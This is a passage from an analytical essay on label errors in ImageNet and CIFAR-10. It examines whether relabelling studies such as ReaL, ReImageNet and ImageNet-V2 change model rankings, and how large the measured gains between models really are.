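Northcutt and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 models on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images, and again found a reversal. On the correctable set, VGG-19 matched 50% of the original labels and 39% of the corrected ones, while VGG-11 matched 28% and 67%. GoogLeNet ranked 1st on the original labels and 10th on the corrected ones.

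The CIFAR-10 result points in the same direction as the ImageNet one but adds very little to it, because CIFAR-10 has very few label errors of this kind. The algorithm flagged 275 images, the workers confirmed 54 errors, and the correctable set contains 18 images. VGG-11 got 12 of them right and VGG-19 got 7. Even in the most favourable case, where VGG-11 got the same 7 right plus 5 more, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16.

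### When a smaller model would overtake

ResNet-18 does better than a larger model on the mislabelled images and worse on the rest, so the two must perform equally well on some mixture. Northcutt and colleagues looked for that mixture by discarding correctly labelled images at random, which increased the correctable set's share of the test set while leaving the models and the 1,428 correctable images unchanged.

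Let $A_C$ be a model's corrected accuracy on the correctable set and $A_B$ its accuracy on the images whose original labels stand. At noise prevalence $N$, its expected corrected accuracy is

$$A(N) = N A_C + (1 - N) A_B$$

Now let $d_B$ be the larger model's lead on the correctly labelled images and $d_C$ the smaller model's lead on the correctable set. The two models tie when these leads cancel out:

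$$(1 - N)\, d_B = N\, d_C$$

Solving for $N$ gives the crossing point:

$$N^* = \frac{d_B}{d_B + d_C}$$

The paper's abstract reports that ResNet-18 outperforms ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images "increases by just 6%". This means six percentage points, from 2.9% to about 9%, so the prevalence would have to triple. In the earlier workshop version by Northcutt and colleagues, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 at 8.6%.

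For two models to cross at 9%, $d_C$ must be about ten times $d_B$. PyTorch's ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are far from meeting this condition. ResNet-50 makes 6.4 percentage points fewer errors than ResNet-18, according to PyTorch's *torchvision.models* documentation, so ResNet-18 would need a lead of about 65 points on the correctable set, but it leads there by only 8.7 points.

Northcutt and colleagues plotted both the PyTorch and the Keras copy of ResNet-50, and their graph has lines at 9%, 31% and 43%, where models change places on the corrected labels. Their measured scores show which models change places at each line. These scores cover the whole test set, so the leads below approximate $d_B$.

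| Larger model | Its lead over ResNet-18 on the whole test set | ResNet-18's lead on the correctable set | Estimated crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 2.0 points | 15.6 points | 11% |
| DenseNet-169 (Keras) | 5.6 | 11.6 | 32% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.7 | 8.7 | 44% |
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 12.5 | 16.1 | 44% |

The first estimate is a little high because the Keras ResNet-50's lead over ResNet-18 was measured on the whole test set, including the mislabelled images, where it matches more of the original labels. If its advantage on the 1,488 dropped images is the same as on the correctable set, removing both groups reduces its lead to 1.6 points and the crossing to 9%, as published. The other estimates hardly change.

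The 9% result belongs to the Keras copy, which performed worse than it should have. Its published accuracy is 74.9%, but Northcutt measured 70.4% and warned that the accuracies published for Keras models are usually higher than anyone can reproduce. Most Keras models fell short by one to three points. The exceptions were ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which fell short by 4.6 to 6.1 points. Those three also rank 28th, 30th and 26th on the corrected labels, while their PyTorch counterparts rank 2nd, 10th and 8th. Something about the Keras weights, or how the models were run, seems to have hurt them on both kinds of image.

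This affects the Keras ResNet-50's crossing point because a handicapped model has both a smaller lead on the good labels and a larger deficit on the corrected ones. Nearly half of its deficit on the correctable set (7.3 of the 15.6 points) comes from answers that match neither the original label nor the corrected one. A model that had only learned more labelling quirks would not give so many of these answers.

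With the better copy of ResNet-50, the headline result would be that ResNet-18 overtakes it when about 43% of the test images have correctable label errors, almost 15 times the share measured in ImageNet. At that point, NASNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same corrected accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 reportedly overtakes VGG-19 when noise prevalence reaches 6%, an increase that the abstract describes as "just 5%". But the dataset's actual noise prevalence is 0.18%, so it would have to rise more than thirtyfold, and the whole calculation depends on the 18 images that make up that 0.18%.

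### What the crossing means for ImageNet and for noisier data

ResNet-18 still trails the larger models on ImageNet as it stands. With corrected labels and the actual noise prevalence of 2.9%, it is behind NASNet by about 11.6 points, PyTorch's ResNet-50 by about 6.2 and even the Keras ResNet-50 by about 1.1. Popular accounts have omitted that the smaller models' advantage holds only on the correctable subset. VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets* reported that larger models performed worse once ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were corrected, and the newsletter article *Labeling Errors Everywhere* has ResNet-18 beating NASNet on the corrected test sets.

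Northcutt and colleagues reply that 2.9% is too low because the algorithm misses many errors. When experts checked unflagged images, 3.2% had a clear alternative label. That implies about 1,400 more correctable images. Including these and dropping the ambiguous images among the unflagged ones would raise the noise prevalence to nearly 7%, which is close to the crossing point for the Keras ResNet-50 but far from the one for the PyTorch copy. The reply also depends on whether ResNet-18 would lead by as much on the extra images, which the paper didn't measure.

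The advice to use smaller models on noisier datasets needs further assumptions. Discarding correctly labelled images raises the share of wrong labels in the test set, but it also changes the mix of images. ImageNet's correctable images are presumably harder or more confusing than average, and they make up more of the test after the discarding. A company with careless labellers may have quite ordinary pictures, with wrong labels scattered among the easy ones. ResNet-18's lead on 1,428 unusual ImageNet pictures is weak evidence that a smaller model would do better on that company's data.

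A company with noisy labels would train its models on them, whereas the experiment used only models trained on ImageNet's labels. Noisier training data might widen ResNet-18's advantage, if larger models do absorb more of the errors, or it might hurt the smaller model just as much. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on data with different amounts of realistic label noise, then scoring them on clean labels. Northcutt and colleagues did not run this test, and they left open why the larger models repeat more errors.

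Kertész (2021) nevertheless cited the finding in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* as one reason for using ten lightweight models to clean the validation set automatically. The process changed 3,565 labels and removed 2,471 images. On the original labels, EfficientNet-L2 trained with Noisy Student beat the much smaller EfficientNet-B2, trained the same way, by 6.9 points. On the cleaned set, L2 led by only 0.1 points, and B2 beat the three other large models Kertész tested.

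The predictions of ten models, including the small EfficientNet-B2 but none of the large models, determined which labels to change and which images to remove. Labels cleaned this way will tend to match the predictions of the models used to clean them, so the result can't show that small models are better at recognising what is in the pictures.

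## The case that progress is real and rankings hold

ResNet-18's wins over larger models come from under 3% of ImageNet's test images. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected those labels, the ranking on the full test set hardly changed. This supports the third view, that a higher score on ImageNet has nearly always meant a better classifier. Models also rank in the same order on new images, under new labels and in counts of serious mistakes. The evidence on the size of the gains is more mixed.

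### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade tuning models against the same 50,000 validation images. If a team tries a hundred settings and publishes the best one, part of its gain will come from luck on those particular images. This is usually called *adaptive overfitting*. It differs from learning a labelling quirk because luck on particular images doesn't carry over to new ones.

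To test for it, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test set. The team collected new pictures from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and repeated ImageNet's labelling task on Mechanical Turk. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who accepted it as an example of its class is its *selection frequency*. The workers also judged some of the old validation images, so the team could choose new pictures with matching selection frequencies. The team removed the wrong labels they noticed, and the final set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images, ten per class.

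They then ran more than 65 models on it, from methods older than AlexNet to the best networks of 2018. Here are six of them:

| Model | Validation images | ImageNet-V2 | Drop | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 | 23 → 24 |
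| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Every model did much worse, but the order barely changed. A straight line fits the scores well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19. If later models had owed their scores to tuning, their gains should have shrunk on the new images, and the slope should have been below 1. Recht and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 new images and found a slope of 1.69.

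A slope above 1 might seem to mean that newer models are less overfitted than older ones, but harder pictures alone would produce it. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Give each classifier a skill $s$, and let the difficulty of the images follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty, accuracy is

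$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising $\mu$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ by the same amount for every classifier. AlexNet's fall from 56.5% to 44.0% is a shift of 0.31 on this scale. The same shift would take NASNet-large from 82.5% to 73.2%, a smaller drop in percentage points because the curve is flatter there. NASNet-large actually scored 72.2%. So the new test set behaves almost exactly as a harder one would. At most about a point is left over for NASNet having been tuned more than AlexNet, and sampling error could explain that point.

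The team also built two easier test sets from the same pool of pictures. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the main version, where the average selection frequency was 0.73, but by only 3.2 points on the version with an average of 0.85. It rose by 2.1 points on the version made from the most often selected pictures, which averaged 0.93. This suggests that harder pictures caused most of the drop on the main version. Recht and colleagues concede, however, that tuning could have led to roughly the same loss of accuracy in every model. A constant loss would change neither the order of the models nor the slope.

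### How much of the drop came from the replication

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in the matching of selection frequencies and explains it with coins. Suppose one pile of coins always lands heads and another pile is fair. If each fair coin is flipped ten times and only the few that land heads every time are kept, their record matches that of the rigged coins. But they are still fair, so they will land heads only about half the time in later flips.

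The new pictures had a similar problem, because ten workers' judgments give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is. Unfiltered Flickr pictures are mostly poor examples of their class, so a high estimate for one of them is often too high. The old validation images had already passed a filter, so a high estimate for them is more likely to be accurate. Matching the two sets on these estimates therefore selects new pictures that are actually harder to recognise than the old ones.

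Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per picture, and found the new pictures harder than the old ones (80.7% against 85.2%). In the original measurements, the new pictures had looked slightly easier (73% against 71%).

The team then estimated how the models would have done on ImageNet-V2 if its true selection frequencies had matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the pictures by the 40-worker readings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because those readings are still noisy, the team also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope became 1.01 ± 0.09.

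This leaves much less room for a constant loss from tuning. It also removes the evidence that gains were larger on new pictures, but the view that progress is real requires only a slope of about 1. The interval of 0.92 to 1.10 is far above the slope of 0.5 to 0.6 for the stronger models under ReaL.

The two slopes come from different models, though. The best model in the 2019 comparison scored 82.9% on the original labels, and seven of the 14 stronger models in the ReaL comparison scored higher. The replication therefore provides little evidence about the range in which the ReaL gains shrank most.

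### New pictures with the old labelling habits

A more basic limit of ImageNet-V2 is that it presumably shares ImageNet's labelling quirks, because Recht and colleagues copied the labelling process as closely as they could. A model that has learned to label kayaks as canoes would then gain credit on both test sets. Learned quirks would carry over just as real recognition does, so a slope of 1 is compatible with any mixture of the two.

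Volkov and colleagues argue that ImageNet's structural problems carry over to ImageNet-V2 at a similar rate. They looked at pictures on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On the old validation images, 4.7% of these shared answers were wrong according to ReImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, 11.2% of them did not match the label. Attributing the difference to bad labels gives 436 mislabelled pictures, which they call a lower bound. This estimate assumes the two models are no more likely to be wrong together on ImageNet-V2 than on the old images, which is doubtful if the ImageNet-V2 pictures are harder.

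Human relabelling gives firmer evidence of label errors. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNet-V2. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels to check the 726 pictures that all 66 supervised models in one test got wrong, and found that 67% had been mislabelled. No model reproduced these wrong labels, so they show that ImageNet-V2 contains errors but not that models can learn them.

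Testing for labelling habits requires changing the labelling process. ReaL did this for the old pictures, and another team did it for both the old and new ones.

### Experts relabel both test sets

For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues collected the top predictions of 72 models, published between 2012 and 2018, on 20,000 validation images and 20,683 images from the replication. Three of them, who had studied the class definitions at length, then judged all 182,597 distinct predictions as correct or incorrect. An image could therefore have several correct labels, and 18.2% of the validation images did.

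Every model scored higher under these labels than under the original ones, by a median of 8.9 points. The two scores were almost linearly related, and few models changed rank. Because people judged each model's actual answers, this is good evidence that the original labels ranked the models of 2012–2018 correctly.

The study also included some stronger models. One of them, Fix-ResNeXt, learned from about a billion Instagram photos before training on ImageNet, and it appears in the ReaL comparison too. Setting it beside ResNet-50 shows how much the size of a gain can depend on who made the labels:

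| Images and labels | ResNet-50 | Fix-ResNeXt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images, original labels | 76.1% | 86.4% | 10.3 |
| Validation images, ReaL | 82.9% | 89.7% | 6.8 |
| 1,000 validation images, labels from Shankar and colleagues | 84.2% | 95.5% | 11.3 |
| 1,000 ImageNet-V2 images, labels from Shankar and colleagues | 75.7% | 89.6% | 13.9 |

The gain shrinks by a third under the ReaL labels but not at all under the experts' labels. It is larger still on new pictures, though there, as before, a harder test widens the differences between models. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the size of the progress was real, as well as the ranking of the models.

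This comparison covers only one pair of models, and with 1,000 images the gain could be off by two or three points. But even 8.5 points would be clearly more than the 6.8 measured with ReaL. The difference may be because ReaL's raters, who were not experts, made most of their mistakes on difficult pictures. A better model has the most to gain on those pictures, so wrong labels there would hide some of its improvement.

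Shankar and colleagues also measured human accuracy. Five of them trained for the task, then labelled 1,000 ImageNet validation images and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2, shuffled together. The best scored 97.3% on the validation images and 96.5% on ImageNet-V2, and each person's two scores were within a point of each other. All the models scored between 5 and 8 points lower on ImageNet-V2. Two of the five people had never seen the test images before, so memory can't explain why their accuracy held steady.

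Bad labels and pictures that nobody could identify therefore don't fully explain the models' drop in accuracy. Models depend on something about the old pictures that people don't need. The cause could be a general weakness on less typical pictures, or could include the constant loss from tuning that Recht and colleagues could not rule out. Either way, it affected weak and strong models alike. However, Shankar and colleagues warned that original accuracy might not remain a good guide to corrected accuracy in future models.

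### The order of models under ReaL

Rankings hold even on ReaL, which is a harder test because gains shrank on its labels. In their appendix, Beyer and colleagues list results for 29 single models, or 406 pairs. One pair ties on the original labels, and only two of the others change order under ReaL. The rank correlation between the original and ReaL scores is 0.999.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because the models' original accuracies range from 56% to 88%. No plausible relabelling would put AlexNet ahead of Noisy Student. The pairs that test the claim are the close ones, and these are the two that swap:

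| Pair | Lead on the original labels | Lead under ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 32x8d (Instagram) | Assemble-ResNet-50, by 0.11 points | ResNeXt-101, by 0.37 |
| SimCLR and ResNet-50 | SimCLR, by 0.46 | ResNet-50, by 0.12 |

Assemble-ResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with improvements to its design and training. The model that overtakes it has twice as many layers, so the deeper network gains from this swap. SimCLR learns from unlabelled pictures first. Beyer and colleagues don't give the size of their SimCLR model, so the second swap isn't evidence for or against small models.

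Neither swap puts a small model ahead of a much larger one from the same family. ResNet-152 still beats ResNet-50, and the large NASNet still beats the mobile version. Nothing in ReaL resembles ResNet-18's rise from last place to first on the correctable set.

### Which mistakes went away

If better scores come from better recognition, stronger models should also make fewer mistakes that people consider obvious. Beyer and colleagues checked this by showing raters model answers that counted as wrong under the original labels or under ReaL. Raters saw the picture, the model's answer, the supposedly correct label and example pictures of the classes, then decided whether the answer was clearly wrong, actually right or impossible to judge. The number of clear mistakes fell steadily as accuracy on the original labels rose.

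Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, did something similar by computer for 962 models. Their program goes through each model's errors and tries a series of explanations, beginning with the most forgiving:

| Explanation | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | "tusker" for an African elephant | no error |
| Missing label | "barn" for a picture labelled "ox" that shows both | no error |
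| Very similar class | "cornet" for a French horn | minor |
| Similar to an object that has no class | "rock beauty" for another reef fish, in a picture labelled "coral reef" | minor |
| Unusual example of its class | "perfume" for an odd-looking whistle | explainable |
| Misleading context | "ski" for a person in a ski mask among mountains | explainable |
| None of these | | severe |

The program needs a rule for each row. For similar classes, Peychev and colleagues sorted most of ImageNet's classes by hand into 161 groups whose members an untrained person might confuse. For misleading context, they used ReaL to find 1,019 pairs of classes that often appear together. If a model names one member of a pair when the picture shows only the other, the program attributes the error to context. The list of unusual examples came from *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), in which a panel of experts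 reviewed all the remaining errors of two leading models by hand.

More accurate models made fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors were severe, so the number of severe errors fell faster than the total. For man-made objects, the decline became about three times as steep once original accuracy passed roughly 80%. On this measure, the original labels understate recent progress. Among the leading models, those with the same corrected accuracy had about the same share of severe errors whatever their size. This does not support the idea that larger models make worse mistakes than smaller ones with equally good scores.

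The automatic sorting is reasonably reliable. For one model, experts had explained 378 errors as something less than severe. The program classified 62 of these as severe and matched the experts' explanation for 73% of the rest. However, it labels an error severe whenever no rule applies, and the rules reflect the researchers' own judgement about which classes are easy to confuse.

The design also misses some errors. Peychev and colleagues describe a sorting process that begins with answers that differ from the original label, so if a model calls a kayak a canoe because ImageNet does, the mistake would apparently never be counted. The result shows that stronger models make fewer bad mistakes of their own, but it doesn't rule out that they also repeat more of ImageNet's mistakes.

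### Rankings on badly labelled images

These studies date from 2019 to 2023, and the best models have improved since. In 2026, Guo tested the ranking of 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, which has much worse labels. It consists of pictures that CLIP, a zero-shot model, misclassified under every crop the benchmark's makers tried, and about half of them come from ImageNet. Selecting pictures that a model gets wrong also selects wrong labels, and according to ReImageNet, 32% of these ImageNet pictures have no correct label in the benchmark.

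Guo's results suggest that rankings can hold even when many labels are wrong. Guo rescored the models on the 4,767 pictures that show an ImageNet class, counting a prediction as correct only if ReImageNet's annotators had found that class in the picture. The old and new rankings agreed with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.93. This measure is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, so about 3.5% of pairs reversed. None of the top ten models moved by more than two places.

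Rankings hold less well across models trained in different ways. On the full validation set, ReImageNet leaves the order of its four supervised models unchanged, but some zero-shot models overtake some of the supervised ones.

### The same order with smaller gains

A ranking contains no information about distances. If a relabelling halved every gain above 80%, the rank correlation would still be exactly 1. The ReaL results include four pairs in which the same design comes in two sizes, and in each of them the larger model wins under both sets of labels by different amounts:

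| Larger and smaller model | Lead on the original labels | Lead under ReaL | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 | 2.14 points | 1.85 | 86% |
| NASNet-A Large and Mobile | 8.68 | 6.41 | 74% |
| Assemble-ResNet-152 and -50 | 1.43 | 0.83 | 58% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d and 32x8d (Instagram) | 2.75 | 0.92 | 33% |

Someone who used the original labels to choose between the two ResNeXt models would have picked the better one, but expected three times the improvement that ReaL shows. If ReaL's mistakes hide some of the gains, as the comparison with the experts' labels suggests, the true share is higher than 33%, though the table alone can't show how much higher.

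Peychev and colleagues, whose labels derive from those of Shankar and colleagues, accept that part of the shrinkage is real. Across their 962 models, the number of valid answers that differ from the original label first rises with accuracy and then falls. They attribute the fall to strong models exploiting biases in the labelling. Guo found a more direct sign on ImageNet-Hard that models match bad labels. Correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but 13% of its answers originally marked correct had named something not in the picture.

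## The case that re-annotated labels are not a neutral measure

Gains that shrink under new labels are evidence about the models only if the new labels are right. The fourth view is that they often aren't, because the people who made them worked from models' suggestions, missed valid answers and disagreed about which original labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 under four sets of new labels. The last two columns cover only the images with a rejected label:

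| New labels | Original labels rejected | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02, rejected labels only | GPT-5.4, rejected labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 2.3% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 62% | 64% |
| ReImageNet | 8.6% | 91.4% | 77.6% | 34% | 44% |
| ReaL | 9.7% | 91.4% | 77.5% | 32% | 39% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 15.3% | 84.7% | 73.9% | 18% | 30% |

EVA-02's original accuracy is about 90.7% on the full validation set and on the smaller samples that Shankar's and Tsipras's teams relabelled. The spread of nearly 12 points in its corrected accuracy therefore comes from the labels, not the choice of pictures. EVA-02 usually gives the original label, so it loses points when labellers reject that label. GPT-5.4 gives the original label less often, and its corrected accuracy varies much less.

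GPT-5.4 is far behind EVA-02 overall, but in every row it does better on the images with rejected labels. Under the labels from Shankar and colleagues, its lead on those images is only nine. This seems to be good evidence that EVA-02 repeats ImageNet's mistakes only if the rejections are correct.

### Did ReaL favour the models that suggested its labels?

Beyer and colleagues took ReaL's candidate labels from six models: VGG-16, Inception v3, BiT-L, the related BiT-M, a fine-tuned CPC v2 (which first learns from unlabelled pictures), and the smaller of two ResNeXt networks trained on Instagram photos. The raters could not accept a valid answer from another model if it wasn't on the resulting shortlist.

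If this mattered much, a model that suggested labels should score higher on ReaL than an outsider with the same original accuracy. Three pairs are within 0.1 points of each other on the original labels:

| Model that suggested labels | Outsider | Original accuracy | ReaL accuracy | Advantage on ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | ResNeXt-101 32x48d (Instagram) | 85.40% and 85.40% | 89.02% and 89.11% | −0.09 |
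| ResNeXt-101 32x8d (Instagram) | NASNet-A Large | 82.65% and 82.60% | 88.19% and 87.56% | +0.63 |
| VGG-16 | CPC v2, linear version | 71.56% and 71.49% | 79.01% and 78.67% | +0.34 |

The average advantage is 0.3 points, and even that may not be due to favouritism. The ResNeXt in the second row was trained on Instagram photos, while NASNet was trained only on ImageNet. The advantage disappears in the first row, where both models used extra data.

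No outsider has the same accuracy as BiT-L, but BiT-L scores about 0.3 points above a straight line between the two nearest outsiders, Fix-ResNeXt and Noisy Student. An effect of this size could matter when comparing the best models. Favouritism could be part of the reason Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L almost disappeared on ReaL.

But it can't explain why the curve flattens. A refit without the six models gives slopes of 0.98 for the weaker half and 0.58 for the stronger half, almost exactly the same as with them.

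This test wouldn't detect a bias that all the models of 2020 shared. Beyer and colleagues checked the shortlists against experts' labels, but those experts had also worked from models' suggestions, so an object that none of the 19 original models suggested wouldn't count as missing.

ReImageNet provides a rough check, because its annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, a zero-shot model, while ReaL's shortlists came from models that had all trained on ImageNet's labels. If suggestions strongly favoured models of the same kind, EVA-02's lead over the chatbots should be clearly smaller on ReImageNet. Its lead over GPT-5.4 falls from 13.9 points on ReaL to 13.7 on ReImageNet, and its lead over Qwen3-VL falls from 15.3 to 14.3.

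### Valid answers that are missing from the labels

Even careful relabelling misses valid answers. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues convened a panel of five people to review all 676 of a leading model's answers that still counted as wrong under multi-label annotations. The panel decided that 298 (44%) were not mistakes, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

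The panel then reviewed 198 answers from a second leading model that nobody had reviewed yet, and accepted 92 of them (46%). So adding the labels found by reviewing one model's answers doesn't complete the labels for the next model.

The best human labeller's accuracy barely changed, from 97.3% to 97.4%, while the first model went from a point behind that person to half a point ahead. The comparison is uneven because the review was designed to check models' mistakes, not people's. The panel also judged about 40% of the models' remaining mistakes to be major.

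To see when missing labels would flatten the curve, let $v$ be the share of images for which a model gives a valid answer, and $m$ the share for which its valid answer is missing from the labels. If the labels have no other faults, its measured accuracy is $v - m$, and the measured gain from one model to a better one is

$$\Delta v - \Delta m$$

Missing labels therefore shrink a gain only if they lower the better model's score more. They probably do, because a weak model's valid answers are mostly obvious objects, which the labels already include. The extra answers a strong model gets right are more often difficult ones, which older models didn't suggest or raters couldn't confirm.

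Guo scored models against the original labels and used ReImageNet to decide which of those labels were wrong. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of AlexNet's apparent mistakes and 42% of those made by the most accurate of 66 supervised models. The better model doesn't necessarily lose more points to wrong labels, because it makes far fewer mistakes in total.

A rough calculation suggests how much of ReaL's flattening could come from missing labels. Noisy Student is wrong on 9.45% of the ReaL images. If 44% of those answers were valid, as the panel found for a different model and different labels, its ReaL accuracy would rise by 4.2 points. The gap between ReaL and original accuracy narrowed by 4.7 points from ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, so this rise would explain almost all of the narrowing. But ResNet-50's accuracy would rise too, by 1.7 points if a tenth of its errors were valid, and missing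 labels would then explain about 2.5 of the 4.7 points.

That tenth is a guess, so I would read the figure only as "about half", and a direct review of both models' errors could easily change it. Beyer and colleagues had raters review models' supposed mistakes and concluded that ReaL had removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes, so a good number may remain.

### How Volkov and colleagues made ReImageNet

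Volkov and colleagues recruited seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, and trained them in-house. The annotators included dog and car enthusiasts but no wildlife experts. They worked on related classes, typically about seven at a time, so nobody had to remember all 1,000.

Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images and wrote a definition of each class that fitted them. The annotator then labelled the images one by one. For each image, the screen showed OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes, with example pictures, and up to five boxes from an object detector. The annotator could use or ignore these suggestions.

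Annotators drew a box around every object that stood out at first glance and gave it a class. A box could have several labels, since a woollen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool". They could also mark a box as uncertain or record that the image contained no ImageNet class. To check consistency, the team sometimes gave the same images to several annotators without telling them.

The rules changed during the work. At first the annotators had to label every visible object, but some objects were a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings. The labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the task to noticeable objects. The annotators are now going through the images again with the final rules and suggestions from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes.

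The team acknowledges that the suggestions may influence the annotators, and that a mistake in a class definition affects every image of that class. The definitions also favour the original labels in one respect, because when the pictures in a class didn't fit its name, the team preferred to change the name and keep the pictures. For example, nearly all the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, show pet ferrets, so the team renamed the class "domestic ferret".

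A model that answers "black-footed ferret" for a pet ferret has learned a labelling quirk, but ReImageNet renames the class, which makes the answer correct. Corrected accuracy on ReImageNet therefore misses quirks that affect a whole class. ReaL similarly misses quirks wherever all the models agreed with the original label. Unlike missing labels, these choices make learned quirks look rarer than they are.

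### Where ReaL and ReImageNet disagree

Guo compared the two relabellings on 48,912 images, leaving out those on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. An original label counts as wrong here if the relabellers rejected it or found no valid class at all:

| | Right under ReaL | Wrong under ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right under ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong under ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

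The two relabellings agree on 86% of the images. Much of this agreement is expected by chance because most labels are right. Two relabellings that marked the same numbers of labels as wrong, but at random, would agree on 77%. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabelling marks as wrong, the two agree on only 31%.

Guo attributes ReaL's higher count mainly to the 6% of images for which its raters accepted none of the suggested classes. ReImageNet's annotators could draw a box around any noticeable object from any class, so they were less likely to leave an image without a label.

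The disagreement between ReaL and ReImageNet weakens the comparison between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4. ReaL gives 3,583 images a single label that differs from the original one. EVA-02 was right on 30% of these images and GPT-5.4 on 38% when scored with ReaL's labels. But when Volkov and colleagues scored the same images with ReImageNet's labels, EVA-02 was right on 71% and GPT-5.4 on 58%. That 13-point lead for EVA-02 is about the same as its lead on the whole test set.

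The likely explanation is that ReaL's raters rejected many original labels that were correct, and EVA-02 lost points for predicting them. If the same people both choose the "mislabelled" images and decide what counts as a correct answer, their mistakes make a supervised model look as if it has learned bad labels. The same problem could affect ReImageNet's result on its own rejected labels. The 3,008 images whose original labels are wrong under both relabellings, about 6% of the total, would make a much better test.

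It also weakens Beyer and colleagues' comparison with the guesser that names a valid object at random, because each wrong rejection lowers the guesser's highest possible score. ReImageNet's annotators accepted 60% of the original labels that count as wrong under ReaL, though that figure includes images ReaL left unlabelled.

The number of labels per image affects that score too. ReaL gives more than one label to 14.9% of the images and ReImageNet to 33.3%. Volkov and colleagues attribute the ReImageNet figure to their original aim of labelling everything. With ReImageNet's labels, the guesser would match the original label on at most 75% of the images that have a valid class, compared with 83.4% under ReaL. It does worse largely because the ReImageNet annotators labelled more of the objects in each image, such as car wheels and T-shirts. How far a model beats this guesser therefore depends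 heavily on how thorough the annotators were.

Some findings hold under both relabellings. Guo found that 61% of the 1,892 validation images that all 66 supervised models got wrong were mislabelled according to ReImageNet, and 69% according to ReaL. The smaller gains among the best models also appear under both, with almost the same slope.

I don't think agreement between ReaL and ReImageNet settles the matter. Two groups of non-experts could make the same kinds of mistake, and the experts' labels from Shankar and colleagues showed no shrinkage between ResNet-50 and Fix-ResNeXt.

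### A second look at the corrections

Kisel and colleagues used an earlier, partial version of ReImageNet to check how reliable their corrections were. They had annotators re-examine the 2,972 images whose original labels had been rejected in the first round. This time each image came with four answers, in random order and without their sources: the original label, the first-round labels, and the predictions of GPT-4o (an older chatbot) and SigLIP 2.

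GPT-4o gave a valid class name that disagreed with the first-round labels on about half of the images. The annotators later adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in 52.6% of the disputed cases where they had originally found one label, and in 49.5% of those where they had found several.

For disputed images with one label, the annotators judged the first-round label completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. That is about 500 of the 1,894 single-label corrections, or roughly a quarter, not counting any mistakes that GPT-4o shared. For disputed images with several labels, the first round was completely wrong in only 8.7% of cases.

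GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the rejected labels rose from 34% to 55% as a result. Some of this rise may come from showing annotators GPT-4o's answers, which makes it easier for them to accept a plausible one. But in 31% of the disputed single-label cases and 47.5% of the others, they kept at least some of their own labels and added nothing from GPT-4o.

A wrong correction also doesn't mean that the original label was right. An annotator might have changed "pier" to "viaduct" in the first round and then to "suspension bridge" in the second. The second round shows that the replacement labels are unreliable on these images, which is a bigger problem for measuring corrected accuracy than for showing that ImageNet has many errors.

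### Animals that only experts can identify

Wild animals make up 27% of ImageNet's classes and are the hardest to relabel. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), ecologists checked all 13,450 validation images in 269 wild-animal classes and found that 12% of the labels were wrong, with more than 90% wrong in some classes. The average is close to ReImageNet's figure for all of ImageNet, so the errors are concentrated in particular groups of species.

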